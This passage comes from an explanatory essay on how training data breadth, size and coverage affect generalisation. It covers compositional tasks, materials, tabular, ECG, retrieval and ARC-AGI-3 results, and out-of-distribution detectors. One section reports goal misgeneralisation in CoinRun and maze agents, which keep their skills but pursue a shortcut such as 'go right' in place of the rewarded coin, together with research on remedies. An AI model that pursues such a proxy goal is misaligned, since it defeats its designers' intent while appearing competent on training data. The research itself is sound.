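where $u_i$ belongs to shape i and $v_j$ to colour j. The 2n training cells give 2n equations for 2n unknowns. The proof treats these equations as independent, which isn't quite right, because one of them follows from the others. But after the subtraction the shape parts add up to zero, and so do the colour parts, which supplies the missing condition. Solving the equations gives every $u_i$ and $v_j$, and adding them gives the representation of every unseen cell. A linear classifier can then separate the shape part from the colour part.

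The proof assumes that the representations add exactly, that every training cell has the same number of images, and that other features vary evenly within each cell. It also requires the parts for different values to point in different enough directions, which is impossible if the representation has too few dimensions for the number of values. Finally, a chain of shared values must link all the training combinations. If shapes 1 and 2 came only in colours 1 and 2, and shapes 3 and 4 only in colours 3 and 4, each value would still appear in two combinations, but no equation would connect the two blocks.

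The larger difficulty is that the networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after training on more than about three quarters of the grid. Few combinations were left to collect by then, so the theorem could save little data. A pre-trained model might already have the additive structure, so Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP and DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. With two combinations per value, the best model in each collection identified at least one attribute with over 90% accuracy. CLIP was better at colour and DINOv2 at shape, but no model reached the perfect accuracy that exact additivity would give.

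They also trained small classifiers on top of the pre-trained representations. On a collection of irregular drawn shapes, the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy rose from 70% with a quarter of the combinations to 95% with nearly all of them. Pre-training therefore reduces the number of combinations needed, but their variety still matters.

The share of the grid covered is only a rough guide, because some selections of combinations are much more informative than others. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports 78.2% success when a robot was trained on a quarter of the 64 task combinations, chosen to include all the relevant pairs, compared with 78.6% when it was trained on all 64.

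### The coin at the end of the level

Two rules can also agree about which actions earn a reward. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program can generate an unlimited number of new levels.

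Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The training levels varied enough in layout for the agents to learn to jump and dodge. But going right led to the coin in every level, so another 100,000 levels from the same generator would not have separated "get the coin" from "go right".

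Success rates can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a program that chose at random among moves to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The paper suggests that the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

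During training the coin was always next to a wall, so the rule "go to the wall" agreed with the reward as well as "go right" did. Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the wall, and the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The same training data had therefore produced two different wrong rules within a single agent.

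When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere. Most of those positions were far from any in training, so distance to the nearest example can't easily explain this success. A more plausible explanation is that the varied positions ruled out "go to the end", and the agent learned "get the coin", which worked everywhere.

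Weakening the correlation is not always enough, however. Agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Why the share of distinguishing examples matters

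In the odds calculation, two wooden forks have the same effect among ten photographs as among ten thousand. Ordinary training is different, because it improves average performance and usually stops a little short of the best possible average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this.

Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a shortcut goal require different behaviour. An agent that follows the shortcut perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1%, for instance, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average. Doubling the number of levels while keeping the same mixture does not change that loss. If training can end with any agent whose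 average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with an agent that follows the shortcut. The theorem shows only that this may happen, since it includes no assumption about which rules a network tends to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three small maze games with α between 0.001% and 10%. In two of the games, agents given ordinary training followed the shortcut until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. The 2% that was sufficient in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. They also trained agents for much longer in the third game. Because the generator kept supplying new levels, the agents saw more data from the same mixture, but this made them only slightly more robust.

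Their remedy raises the share of distinguishing levels during training by favouring levels with high regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so favouring high regret tends to select distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all such procedures prevented the failure when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. The strongest worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, but it needed the exact maximum reward for each level. With an estimated maximum, one of the procedures did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. Selection can't help if the generator never produces a distinguishing level, unless the procedure can also alter levels to create one.

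Armstrong and colleagues tried to distinguish the two rules with very little new information about the reward. Their method compared the original training data with images from 50 levels that had randomly placed coins, without using any rewards from those levels. It produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the new levels with the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, without the person's choice, collected it in 65.42%. This fits the odds calculation, in which a single well-chosen answer can distinguish two rules when thousands of ordinary levels cannot. The evidence is limited because it comes from one game and the method is the proprietary product of the company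 that tested it.

Researchers still cannot reliably predict which of several goals an agent will follow. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how well an agent's training history predicts its behaviour in new situations, using agents trained on one goal object or on two in succession.

### When a wide enough range produces a general rule

Narrow training data can also favour a narrow rule. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied this in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to work out a new task from examples in its input, without changing its adjustable numbers. Each task was a linear function, which multiplies ten input numbers by ten hidden weights and adds the results. The model received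 up to 50 input-output examples and had to predict the next output.

The ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space. Goddard and colleagues trained the models only on tasks whose directions were within an angle φ of a fixed direction. A small φ made the training tasks similar, and a φ of 180° included every direction. The researchers then tested the models on tasks at all angles, including nearly opposite ones.

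When φ was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks from the training range and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did roughly equally well in every direction. The threshold was higher, about 135°, when the outputs were noisy and also when the task was to sort inputs into two classes. Networks with two, three and ten layers had the same threshold, so adding layers did not make up for a narrow range of tasks.

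The narrow models had learned a different method from the wide ones. The wide models performed much like ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, which needs ten noise-free examples to determine ten weights. With fewer than ten examples, the narrow models predicted better than least squares because their method in effect restricted the weights to the range used in training. This restriction improved their scores during training but caused their errors outside that range.

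Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks to separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their range. Models trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even from the same range. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks within that range but not beyond it. Only models trained on enough tasks from a wide range did well everywhere. More tasks of a familiar kind can therefore improve performance within the training range without improving it elsewhere.

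The wide models also did better than the odds calculation predicts. A learner that applied Bayes' rule and started from the training range would give every task outside that range zero probability, so it would choose weights inside the range whatever examples it saw. The transformers already did better than this learner on nearly opposite tasks when φ was 45°, though their errors there remained large until φ reached the threshold. Something in the network or the training procedure favoured a more general method, so a learner's biases can help as well as hinder it in new situations.

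A range of 120° covers three quarters of all possible task directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The threshold stayed near 120° in both cases, which suggests that the angle matters more than the share of the space covered. For one type of non-linear function, the threshold was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the tasks, so these thresholds are unlikely to carry over to language models.

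The result also covers only new tasks whose inputs come from the same distribution as before. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers failed when the inputs changed instead. They suggest that those models had trained on too narrow a range of inputs, and when they tested this idea, they found a similar but noisier threshold. Other researchers found that transformers largely failed when the relation between the examples and the correct answer changed, even after training on diverse tasks.

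## How error on new cases changes as the training set grows

As the training set grows, error on new inputs falls in some published learning curves, levels off in others and rises in others. Materials science has examples of all three, because researchers can remove a whole class of materials from the training set and then test a model on that class. Li, Rubungo and colleagues did this in more than 700 tasks in a 2025 study in *Communications Materials*.

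In one task, the researchers might withhold every magnesium-containing material from training. In others, they withheld every material with an element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The models then had to predict each withheld material's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when the material forms from its elements. The data came from three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations, with between 76,000 and about a million entries each. The models ranged from simple ensembles of decision trees to ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of connected atoms.

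Most of the tasks were easy. Li, Rubungo and colleagues scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test materials, and negative for anything worse. On the database with 146,000 entries, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks that withheld a single element, and an ensemble of boosted trees did so in 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 in every task that withheld a space group, one of the finer symmetry classes.

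The models' inputs make these results less surprising. Most of the models receive each element as a list of properties, such as its row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A withheld metal therefore has similar properties to its neighbours in the table, which are in the training set. LLM-Prop takes text descriptions of crystals instead of such a list. It did well on familiar materials but was the worst model in most of the tasks that withheld an element. Symmetry classes are also a poor guide to novelty. A slight distortion moves a cubic crystal into a different class, so removing all cubic crystals leaves many near-copies of them in the training set.

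A good description of the elements can make up for a small dataset. Li, Rubungo and colleagues assembled about 1,200 structures from six metals, chromium to copper, and withheld one metal at a time from training. The boosted trees scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the withheld metal, against 0.93 on familiar materials.

The hard cases were mostly nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN consistently predicted formation energies that were too high for compounds of hydrogen and oxygen. It still ranked these compounds fairly well, with a correlation between predicted and true values of about 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. A simple linear correction could remove much of this kind of error, but fitting it would require some hydrogen compounds, which the training set lacks.

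### How the materials study measured coverage

To find out why some tasks were hard, Li, Rubungo and colleagues compared the positions of the withheld and training materials. They took each material's representation, or its input properties for the trees, and reduced these long lists of numbers to a two-dimensional map using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring materials together. They then placed a smooth bump over every training material on the map and combined the bumps into a density. They counted a withheld material as covered if the density at its position was above 0.001.

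| Withheld materials | Share covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any with five or more elements | 92% | Error below that on familiar test materials |
| Any with an element from the fifth row | 93% | Good overall |
| Any with magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² for the uncovered 24% |
| Any with oxygen | 13% | R² close to 0 for the uncovered 87% |
| Any with hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 for the covered 13% |

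Coverage in this sense explains much of how well the models did. They did well on the few withheld materials that lay among the training materials, even in tasks that went badly overall. They did badly on those that lay outside, even in the magnesium task, which went well overall.

The measure is rough, though. A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances in a representation with many dimensions, so two materials may be close on the map but quite far apart in the representation. The density also differs from the coverage radius because it depends on the share of training materials nearby. Doubling the dataset with the same mixture of materials brings the nearest example closer but leaves the density about the same. A rare type of crystal could fall below the threshold even if the training set contains a close match. The threshold of 0.001 is also arbitrary.

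Average error tends to fall as density rises, but Li, Rubungo and colleagues acknowledge that individual materials depart from this trend in both directions. ALIGNN's representation also comes from training without the withheld element, so, as with the dogs and cats in the first section, an overlap on the map could mean that the network never learned to tell the two kinds of material apart. The model did predict the covered hydrogen compounds well, which is some reassurance.

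### Why error on hydrogen compounds rose

The learning curves are separate evidence that the distinction matters. Li, Rubungo and colleagues withheld a class of materials, then drew random training sets of increasing size from the rest. The error on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. Predictions for fluorine compounds were already poor with 100 training examples and got worse as the set grew to 100,000. For hydrogen compounds in the same database, the error first fell and then rose.

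Error rose most in the database with a million entries. As the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The error on familiar materials kept falling over the same range, so the network had not run out of capacity to learn.

With 1% of the available training data, the errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero and fairly tightly bunched. With more data, they spread out and shifted towards overestimates, as we would expect if the network was learning rules that hold for other elements and applying them more strongly to hydrogen, where they fail. Li, Rubungo and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and found some support for a chemical cause. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the second model's corrections depended much more on which elements a material contained than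 on how its atoms were arranged. They describe the effect as overfitting to the training materials and leave its root cause to future work.

Part of the increase may come from longer training instead of the data themselves. ALIGNN was set to make 25 passes through the training set, whatever its size, so a network with a million examples made a hundred times as many updates as one with 10,000. Li, Rubungo and colleagues also varied training time on its own. When they trained boosted trees without fluorine, the error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose, while the error on familiar materials kept falling. Their experiments show that scaling up training in the ordinary way can make a model worse outside the covered region, but they don't isolate the number of examples as the cause.

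The harm was also limited to a minority of the tasks. More data improved predictions for materials with five or more elements but worsened them on the fluorine task, so testing on only one of these would have led to a different conclusion about new materials than testing on only the other.

### When more data helps on unfamiliar inputs

The best-known argument for scale comes from an earlier paper, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared many models on test inputs from the training distribution (ID) and from a different one (OOD). The tests used everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and included a task of estimating an object's orientation. Models that were more accurate on the ID inputs were also more accurate on the OOD inputs, and when one accuracy was plotted against the other, the points lay close to a line.

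The relationship held across network designs, training times and training set sizes. If more data raises accuracy on familiar inputs and the model stays on the line, accuracy on the new inputs must rise too. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that familiar data does nothing for new situations.

Accuracy on new photographs can rise in a straight line with accuracy on familiar ones and still be much lower. Suppose models with 80% accuracy on familiar photographs have 55% on new ones, and models with 90% on familiar photographs have 65% on new ones. All of the improvement carries over, but the models are still 25 points worse on the new photographs. The correlation also does not test the moderate version of the claim. The linear pattern is also not universal, since Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of small photographs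 and for the classification of tissue samples.

Many of their OOD tests may also have been OOD only statistically, with inputs that still lay in regions the training data covered, as most materials with five or more elements did. If so, we should expect the ordinary improvement from more data, and the line is weaker evidence about inputs outside every covered region.

A study of search engines tests this more directly by measuring the effect of data size alone. A dense retrieval model turns a query and each passage into a list of numbers, then ranks the passages by how well their lists match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained one series of these models in English and another in Chinese, using between 30,000 and 480,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage, drawn at random from web search data.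 They tested the English models on 18 other datasets spanning nine kinds of retrieval task, and the Chinese models on five datasets that included shopping, medicine and news. None of the models received further training on these datasets.

The loss, a measure of how badly a model picked out the relevant passage from among random ones, followed a power law in the number n of training pairs:

$$L(n) = \left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{\eta} + \delta$$

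D and η are constants that set the height and steepness of the curve. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving δ as the floor. For the English models, the floor was 0.08 on the new datasets and 0.05 on the familiar one. For the Chinese models, it was lower on the new datasets (0.12) than on the familiar one (0.19). Liu and colleagues think that wrong or missing relevance labels may account for some of the remaining loss. If so, the floors are partly due to the test sets and not the models.

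The curves fitted almost perfectly, but a close fit is easier to get when each curve has three adjustable constants and only five training sizes to match. Even so, more data clearly reduced the loss on the new datasets, and Liu and colleagues report that it helped more there than on the familiar one.

The additional pairs almost certainly also widened what the training set covered. People ask a web search engine about illnesses, films and washing machines, so a random sample sixteen times as large includes many topics that the smaller one missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they provide "a richer variety of samples". For the cutlery recogniser, this would be more like visiting sixteen times as many kitchens than taking sixteen times as many photographs in one kitchen. The study is good evidence that a larger sample from a broad source helps with new tasks,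 but because size and breadth increased together, it is weak evidence about what happens when a training set grows without becoming broader.

### What carries over from familiar to unfamiliar heart recordings

The same problem arises in medicine, where a model trained on one group of patients has to work for others. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained more than 120 models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Their collection held 2.3 million recordings, and when they varied the amount of data, they used between about a thousand and a million. Some models learned to predict six expert diagnoses. Others learned without labels, for instance by filling in hidden heartbeats. Both groups included ResNets, which look for local patterns in a signal, and transformers.

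They then related the loss on new datasets to the loss on familiar recordings. Each of the two has its own floor, E, which is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. What lies above the floor is the excess loss, and the two excesses follow

$$L_{\text{OOD}} - E_{\text{OOD}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{ID}} - E_{\text{ID}})^{\kappa}$$

K is a constant for each new dataset. The exponent κ determines how much of a proportional improvement carries over. If κ is 1, halving the excess on familiar recordings also halves it on the new ones. In nearly every case κ was below 1. The averages for the four kinds of model imply quite different benefits:

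| Kind of model | Average κ | Fall in excess OOD loss when excess ID loss halves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained without labels | 0.466 | 28% |
| ResNet, trained without labels | 0.270 | 17% |
| ResNet, trained on six diagnoses | 0.133 | 9% |
| Transformer, trained on six diagnoses | 0.128 | 8% |

Progress on familiar recordings therefore carried over only partly, and even a perfect result on them would not remove the separate floor for the new dataset. The models trained without labels transferred much better, and their OOD loss also fell more as training data was added. A network trained to predict six diagnoses mainly needs to keep the information that distinguishes those six, while one trained to fill in hidden heartbeats has to keep much more of the signal. Some of that additional information may help with a diagnosis outside the six, such as a structural heart defect.

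The set-up favours scale in three ways. First, for every new dataset, Li, Bonassi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of the model's representation, using labelled examples from that dataset, so the test doesn't measure whether the original model could have handled the new patients without such examples. Second, they reported the best result from any point in the pre-training run, which would hide it if a model improved at first and then got worse, as the boosted trees did on fluorine. Third, the formula they fitted to data size allows the loss to fall or stay level as data grows, but not to rise.

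The added recordings came from the same collection but from more patients, some of whom presumably had heart conditions that were rare or absent in the smaller samples. A model trained without labels can learn from these recordings even if none of the six diagnoses applies, so the larger training sets probably covered a wider range of cases in this study too.

Adding more kinds of labels helped less reliably. On a different collection, Li, Bonassi and colleagues increased the number of diagnoses in training from 9 to 927. Accuracy on familiar recordings improved consistently, but the effect on a new dataset depended heavily on which diagnoses they added.

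### Ten million rows from the same years

A more demanding test would make the training set many times larger while keeping its source the same. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) come close to this in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, using eight tabular datasets, where each row is an example and each column is a feature. The tasks include predicting flight delays, cooking times, the weather and bank fraud. For each task, they trained models on 10,000 to around ten million rows, repeatedly doubling the number, and kept the test rows fixed.

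In seven of the eight tasks, the main test rows came from a later period than the training rows. For example, the flight delay models were trained on flights from 2016 to 2022 and tested on flights from 2024. A second set of test rows came from the training period, as an in-distribution comparison. Ten million flights from 2016 to 2022 cover those years more densely than ten thousand do, but none of them is from 2024. The larger training sets therefore added many more rows but comparatively little variety, although a small random sample will miss some rare kinds of row.

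More training data still mostly reduced error on the later period. On many tasks the error was still falling at the largest training sizes, though on one task, predicting movements in a financial market, it levelled off at around a million rows. The gains could be small. On cooking times, the error of XGBoost, a standard method, fell from 0.4893 with 10,000 rows to 0.4769 with all nine million, a reduction of about 2.5% for 900 times as much data. The available columns surely can't fully predict cooking times, so this may be a much larger share of the reduction that any model could have achieved.

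These results are the best evidence here against the strongest version of the claim, and they fit the moderate one. They also depended on how the models were selected. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, stop training each when it performs best on a separate validation set, and keep the best version. In the results above, the validation rows also came from after the training period, which for flights meant 2023.

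Rubachev and colleagues then repeated the experiment with validation rows from the training period. With small training sets, this made little difference. From about a million rows upwards, the error on the familiar period could keep falling while the error on the later period rose. This effect was clearest for plain neural networks on weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, usually improved less or got slightly worse.

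The size of the chosen network seems to be part of the reason. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 networks, each with about ten thousand to ten million adjustable numbers. On familiar rows, larger networks did better on almost all the datasets, and their advantage grew with the training set. On rows from the later period, about 100,000 adjustable numbers were enough for the best performance on most datasets. A developer who validates on familiar rows will therefore tend to pick a larger network as the training set grows. The extra capacity brings little or no benefit in the later period and may fit patterns that no longer hold.

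This also matters for the materials study. Li, Rubungo and colleagues chose their models' settings by accuracy on randomly selected materials and used the same settings for every task, because tuning separately for each of the 700 tasks would have taken too much computation. Settings chosen with a few hydrogen compounds in the validation set might have produced a flatter curve, but nobody can tell from the published results.

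### A training set with a season missing

Rubachev and colleagues then narrowed the training data. For the weather task, they kept only the latest tenth of the training rows, which covered late spring 2023, and tested on July. They note that more rows from this period do not supply the missing seasons. For flight delays, they kept only March to December 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted air travel, and again tested on 2024. For cooking times, they kept the earliest quarter of the rows.

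Two kinds of model received between 5,000 and 40,000 rows from conditions closer to those of the test. A plain neural network used these rows only for validation, to choose its settings and when to stop training. TabPFN, a pre-trained model that uses in-context learning, received them in its input along with the other training rows.

The closer rows improved TabPFN's performance substantially when the training set was small, and more of them improved it further. But TabPFN's error on the test period began to rise as the number of rows from the narrow window increased. One possible explanation is that the closer rows were diluted, since 5,000 of them make up a third of the input when there are 10,000 others, but less than 1% when there are 640,000. The neural network was generally more stable and sometimes kept improving as the narrow training set grew. Giving it 40,000 validation rows instead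 of 5,000 made little difference.

The same extra spring weather could therefore help or hurt with July, depending on how the model used a small sample of June. This weakens the general claim that familiar data is useless or harmful for new conditions, since a neural network could benefit from it with some guidance. It also weakens the claim that volume alone is enough, because the guidance had to come from outside the window. Developers can provide that guidance only when they know roughly which conditions to expect and have some examples of them.

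### How wrong labels can reverse the relationship

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how more data can improve accuracy on familiar inputs and reduce it on new ones. The explanation requires label noise, meaning that some training labels are wrong, and nuisance features, which are properties of the input unrelated to the correct answer.

Suppose 5% of the labels on the cutlery photographs are wrong, and the recogniser is large enough to fit every label. It can't use shape to fit a fork labelled "spoon", so it has to rely on some incidental detail of that photograph, perhaps the weave of the tablecloth. Such details are faint in the familiar kitchens, where relying on them does hardly any damage, but in a kitchen with boldly patterned tablecloths they may outweigh the shape.

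A simplified linear model lets us work out the sizes involved. Let shape contribute +1 to the score of a fork and −1 to that of a spoon, with the recogniser answering "fork" whenever the total is above zero. There are also p nuisance features, whose values are random and have a typical size τ in the training photographs. To fit a mislabelled fork, the nuisance features together have to move its score from +1 to −1, a shift of 2. If p is much larger than the number of photographs, the smallest weights that do this for m mislabelled photographs also add a random disturbance to the score of every later photograph. The variance of that disturbance is roughly

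$$\frac{4m}{p}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}}}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau_{\text{new}}$ is the typical size of the nuisance features in the later photographs.

With 100,000 nuisance features and 5,000 photographs, 250 of them mislabelled, the disturbance in familiar kitchens has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it almost never reverses a score of 1. In a kitchen where the nuisance features are ten times as strong, the standard deviation is 1, and the recogniser gets about 16% of the objects wrong. With 15,000 photographs from the original kitchens, 750 are mislabelled. The standard deviation in familiar kitchens rises to only about 0.17, but in the new kitchen it reaches 1.7, and the recogniser gets about 28% of the objects wrong.

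This calculation assumes that the recogniser distinguishes shapes perfectly from the start, but the additional photographs would normally improve that ability. Its accuracy can therefore rise in familiar kitchens while falling in the new one, and a developer who tests only in familiar kitchens would see only the improvement.

All of these conditions are necessary. If the labels are correct, the network has nothing to memorise, and if the nuisance features are no stronger in the new kitchen, the memorised details do no harm. A smaller network, or one that stops training early, may never fit the wrong labels. This agrees with the tabular results, where validation on later rows prevented most of the damage and the later period gave larger networks little advantage. Rubachev and colleagues point out the resemblance, but similar results don't prove that the mechanism is the same. A shortcut that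 stops working in the later period could have much the same effect without any wrong labels.

Memorised noise explains the hydrogen results less well. The labels in the materials databases come from calculations, so random labelling mistakes are a less obvious problem. Noise should also push predictions up about as often as down, but the errors on hydrogen compounds shifted mostly towards overestimates. Although the wider spread of the errors is compatible with noise, the consistent overestimates look more like the result of a rule that works for other elements but not for hydrogen.

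### New games and undisclosed training data

None of these experiments involves the most capable current models, some of which now do very well on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports that people can solve all of the games. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

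By September 2026, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% on non-public games with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the state of a game to the model and returns the model's moves, and the Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps its earlier reasoning available between moves. Scores are comparable only within the same harness. Many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with the 62.7%.

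The claim that trained models always fail in new situations is therefore out of date. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, so it wasn't just trying everything until something worked. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

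The result does not establish that a larger training set helped, because OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra trained on. The training data may have been larger than that of earlier models, broader, or both. It may also have included many similar games, since ARC Prize has made some of its games public and a developer could write others like them. In that case, the hidden games would be new in their details but might lie within a region the training data covered. The scores of successive models don't form a learning curve either, because the models differ in much more than their training sets. Astra's own score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, although the training data was the same.

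## Whether more familiar data helps a model notice that an input is new

A wrong label does less harm if a separate detector flags the photograph as new and passes it to a person. Training on more photographs of steel forks might leave the wooden fork mislabelled but make it easier to flag. Whether that happens depends on how the detector scores an input.

### How detectors score an input

A detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is based on the classifier's confidence. A classifier computes one number for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The score rises as the highest probability falls. If the recogniser gives "fork" a probability of 0.98, the detector doesn't flag the photograph, but if the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it probably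 does. Some detectors instead use the largest logit or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the labels.

Other detectors measure how far the input's representation lies from those of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which in its squared form is

$$d^2(x) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

z is the representation of the input x, and μ_c is the average representation of class c. The covariance Σ measures how much representations of the same class vary in each direction. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar examples hardly vary. Suppose the representations of forks have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A deviation of 0.5 from the average adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction but 25 in the second.

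A density-based detector uses a generative model to estimate how likely the training distribution is to produce an input, and flags inputs with a low estimated density.

Developers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and flag the inputs on which they disagree. Such a group of models is an ensemble. Its disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from missing data and that suitable data could remove. One standard measure is

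$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

where H is the entropy. If half the models are certain that a photograph shows a fork and the other half that it shows a spoon, the average prediction is 50% for each. That has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has none, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. If every model answers 50% for each, both terms are 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The models then agree that the photograph is ambiguous, perhaps because it is badly blurred.

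### A precise threshold on a weak score

Researchers mostly judge detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of new inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen new input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

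The other common measure is the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 5% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of new inputs that still pass. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, since a detector that constantly flags familiar inputs is of little use.

Suppose the scores of familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of new inputs are normally distributed with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the familiar inputs but misses 74% of the new ones, because it is only 0.645 standard deviations above their mean.

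A developer has to estimate that threshold from familiar examples. With 100 of them, the estimate is typically off by about 0.21, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the miss rate anywhere from 67% to 80%. With 10,000 examples the typical error is about 0.02, and the miss rate settles between 73% and 75%. The extra familiar data makes the detector predictable, but most new inputs still pass. A feature that separates the two groups more widely does far more:

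| Distance between the two means | AUROC | New inputs missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |

An AUROC of 0.92 may look excellent, but the detector behind it still misses more than a third of the new inputs.

The example assumes that more familiar data changes only the threshold, but in practice it can also improve the score. If a representation consists of 2,048 numbers, its covariance has about two million separate entries, and with fewer than 2,048 examples the Mahalanobis distance isn't defined without some correction. A detector built on a few hundred steel forks should therefore improve as more arrive, until it models ordinary forks accurately. After that, further improvement requires a better representation.

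### Differences that the training task did not reward

The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks from the first section was 95% accurate on its own three classes, but its representations of dogs overlapped with those of cats. When Li, Lu and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs, the AUROC was only 0.537. If the scores were normally distributed, as in the example above, the detector would miss about 93% of the dogs at a 5% false alarm rate. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

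To find out how much of the failure comes from the representation, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the representations of familiar and new images to tell the two apart. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would not have examples of the new images in advance. The familiar images came from the thousand categories of ImageNet, and one of the new sets, ImageNet-OOD, contained photographs from other categories. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the familiar images from the harder sets of new ones. Li, Lu and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but that is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot.

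Even when the representation contains the relevant difference, the Mahalanobis distance can still miss it, because it adds up deviations in every direction, including many that have nothing to do with novelty. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular set of new images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and on pictures of plants and animals. No amount of familiar data alone can show which directions to keep.

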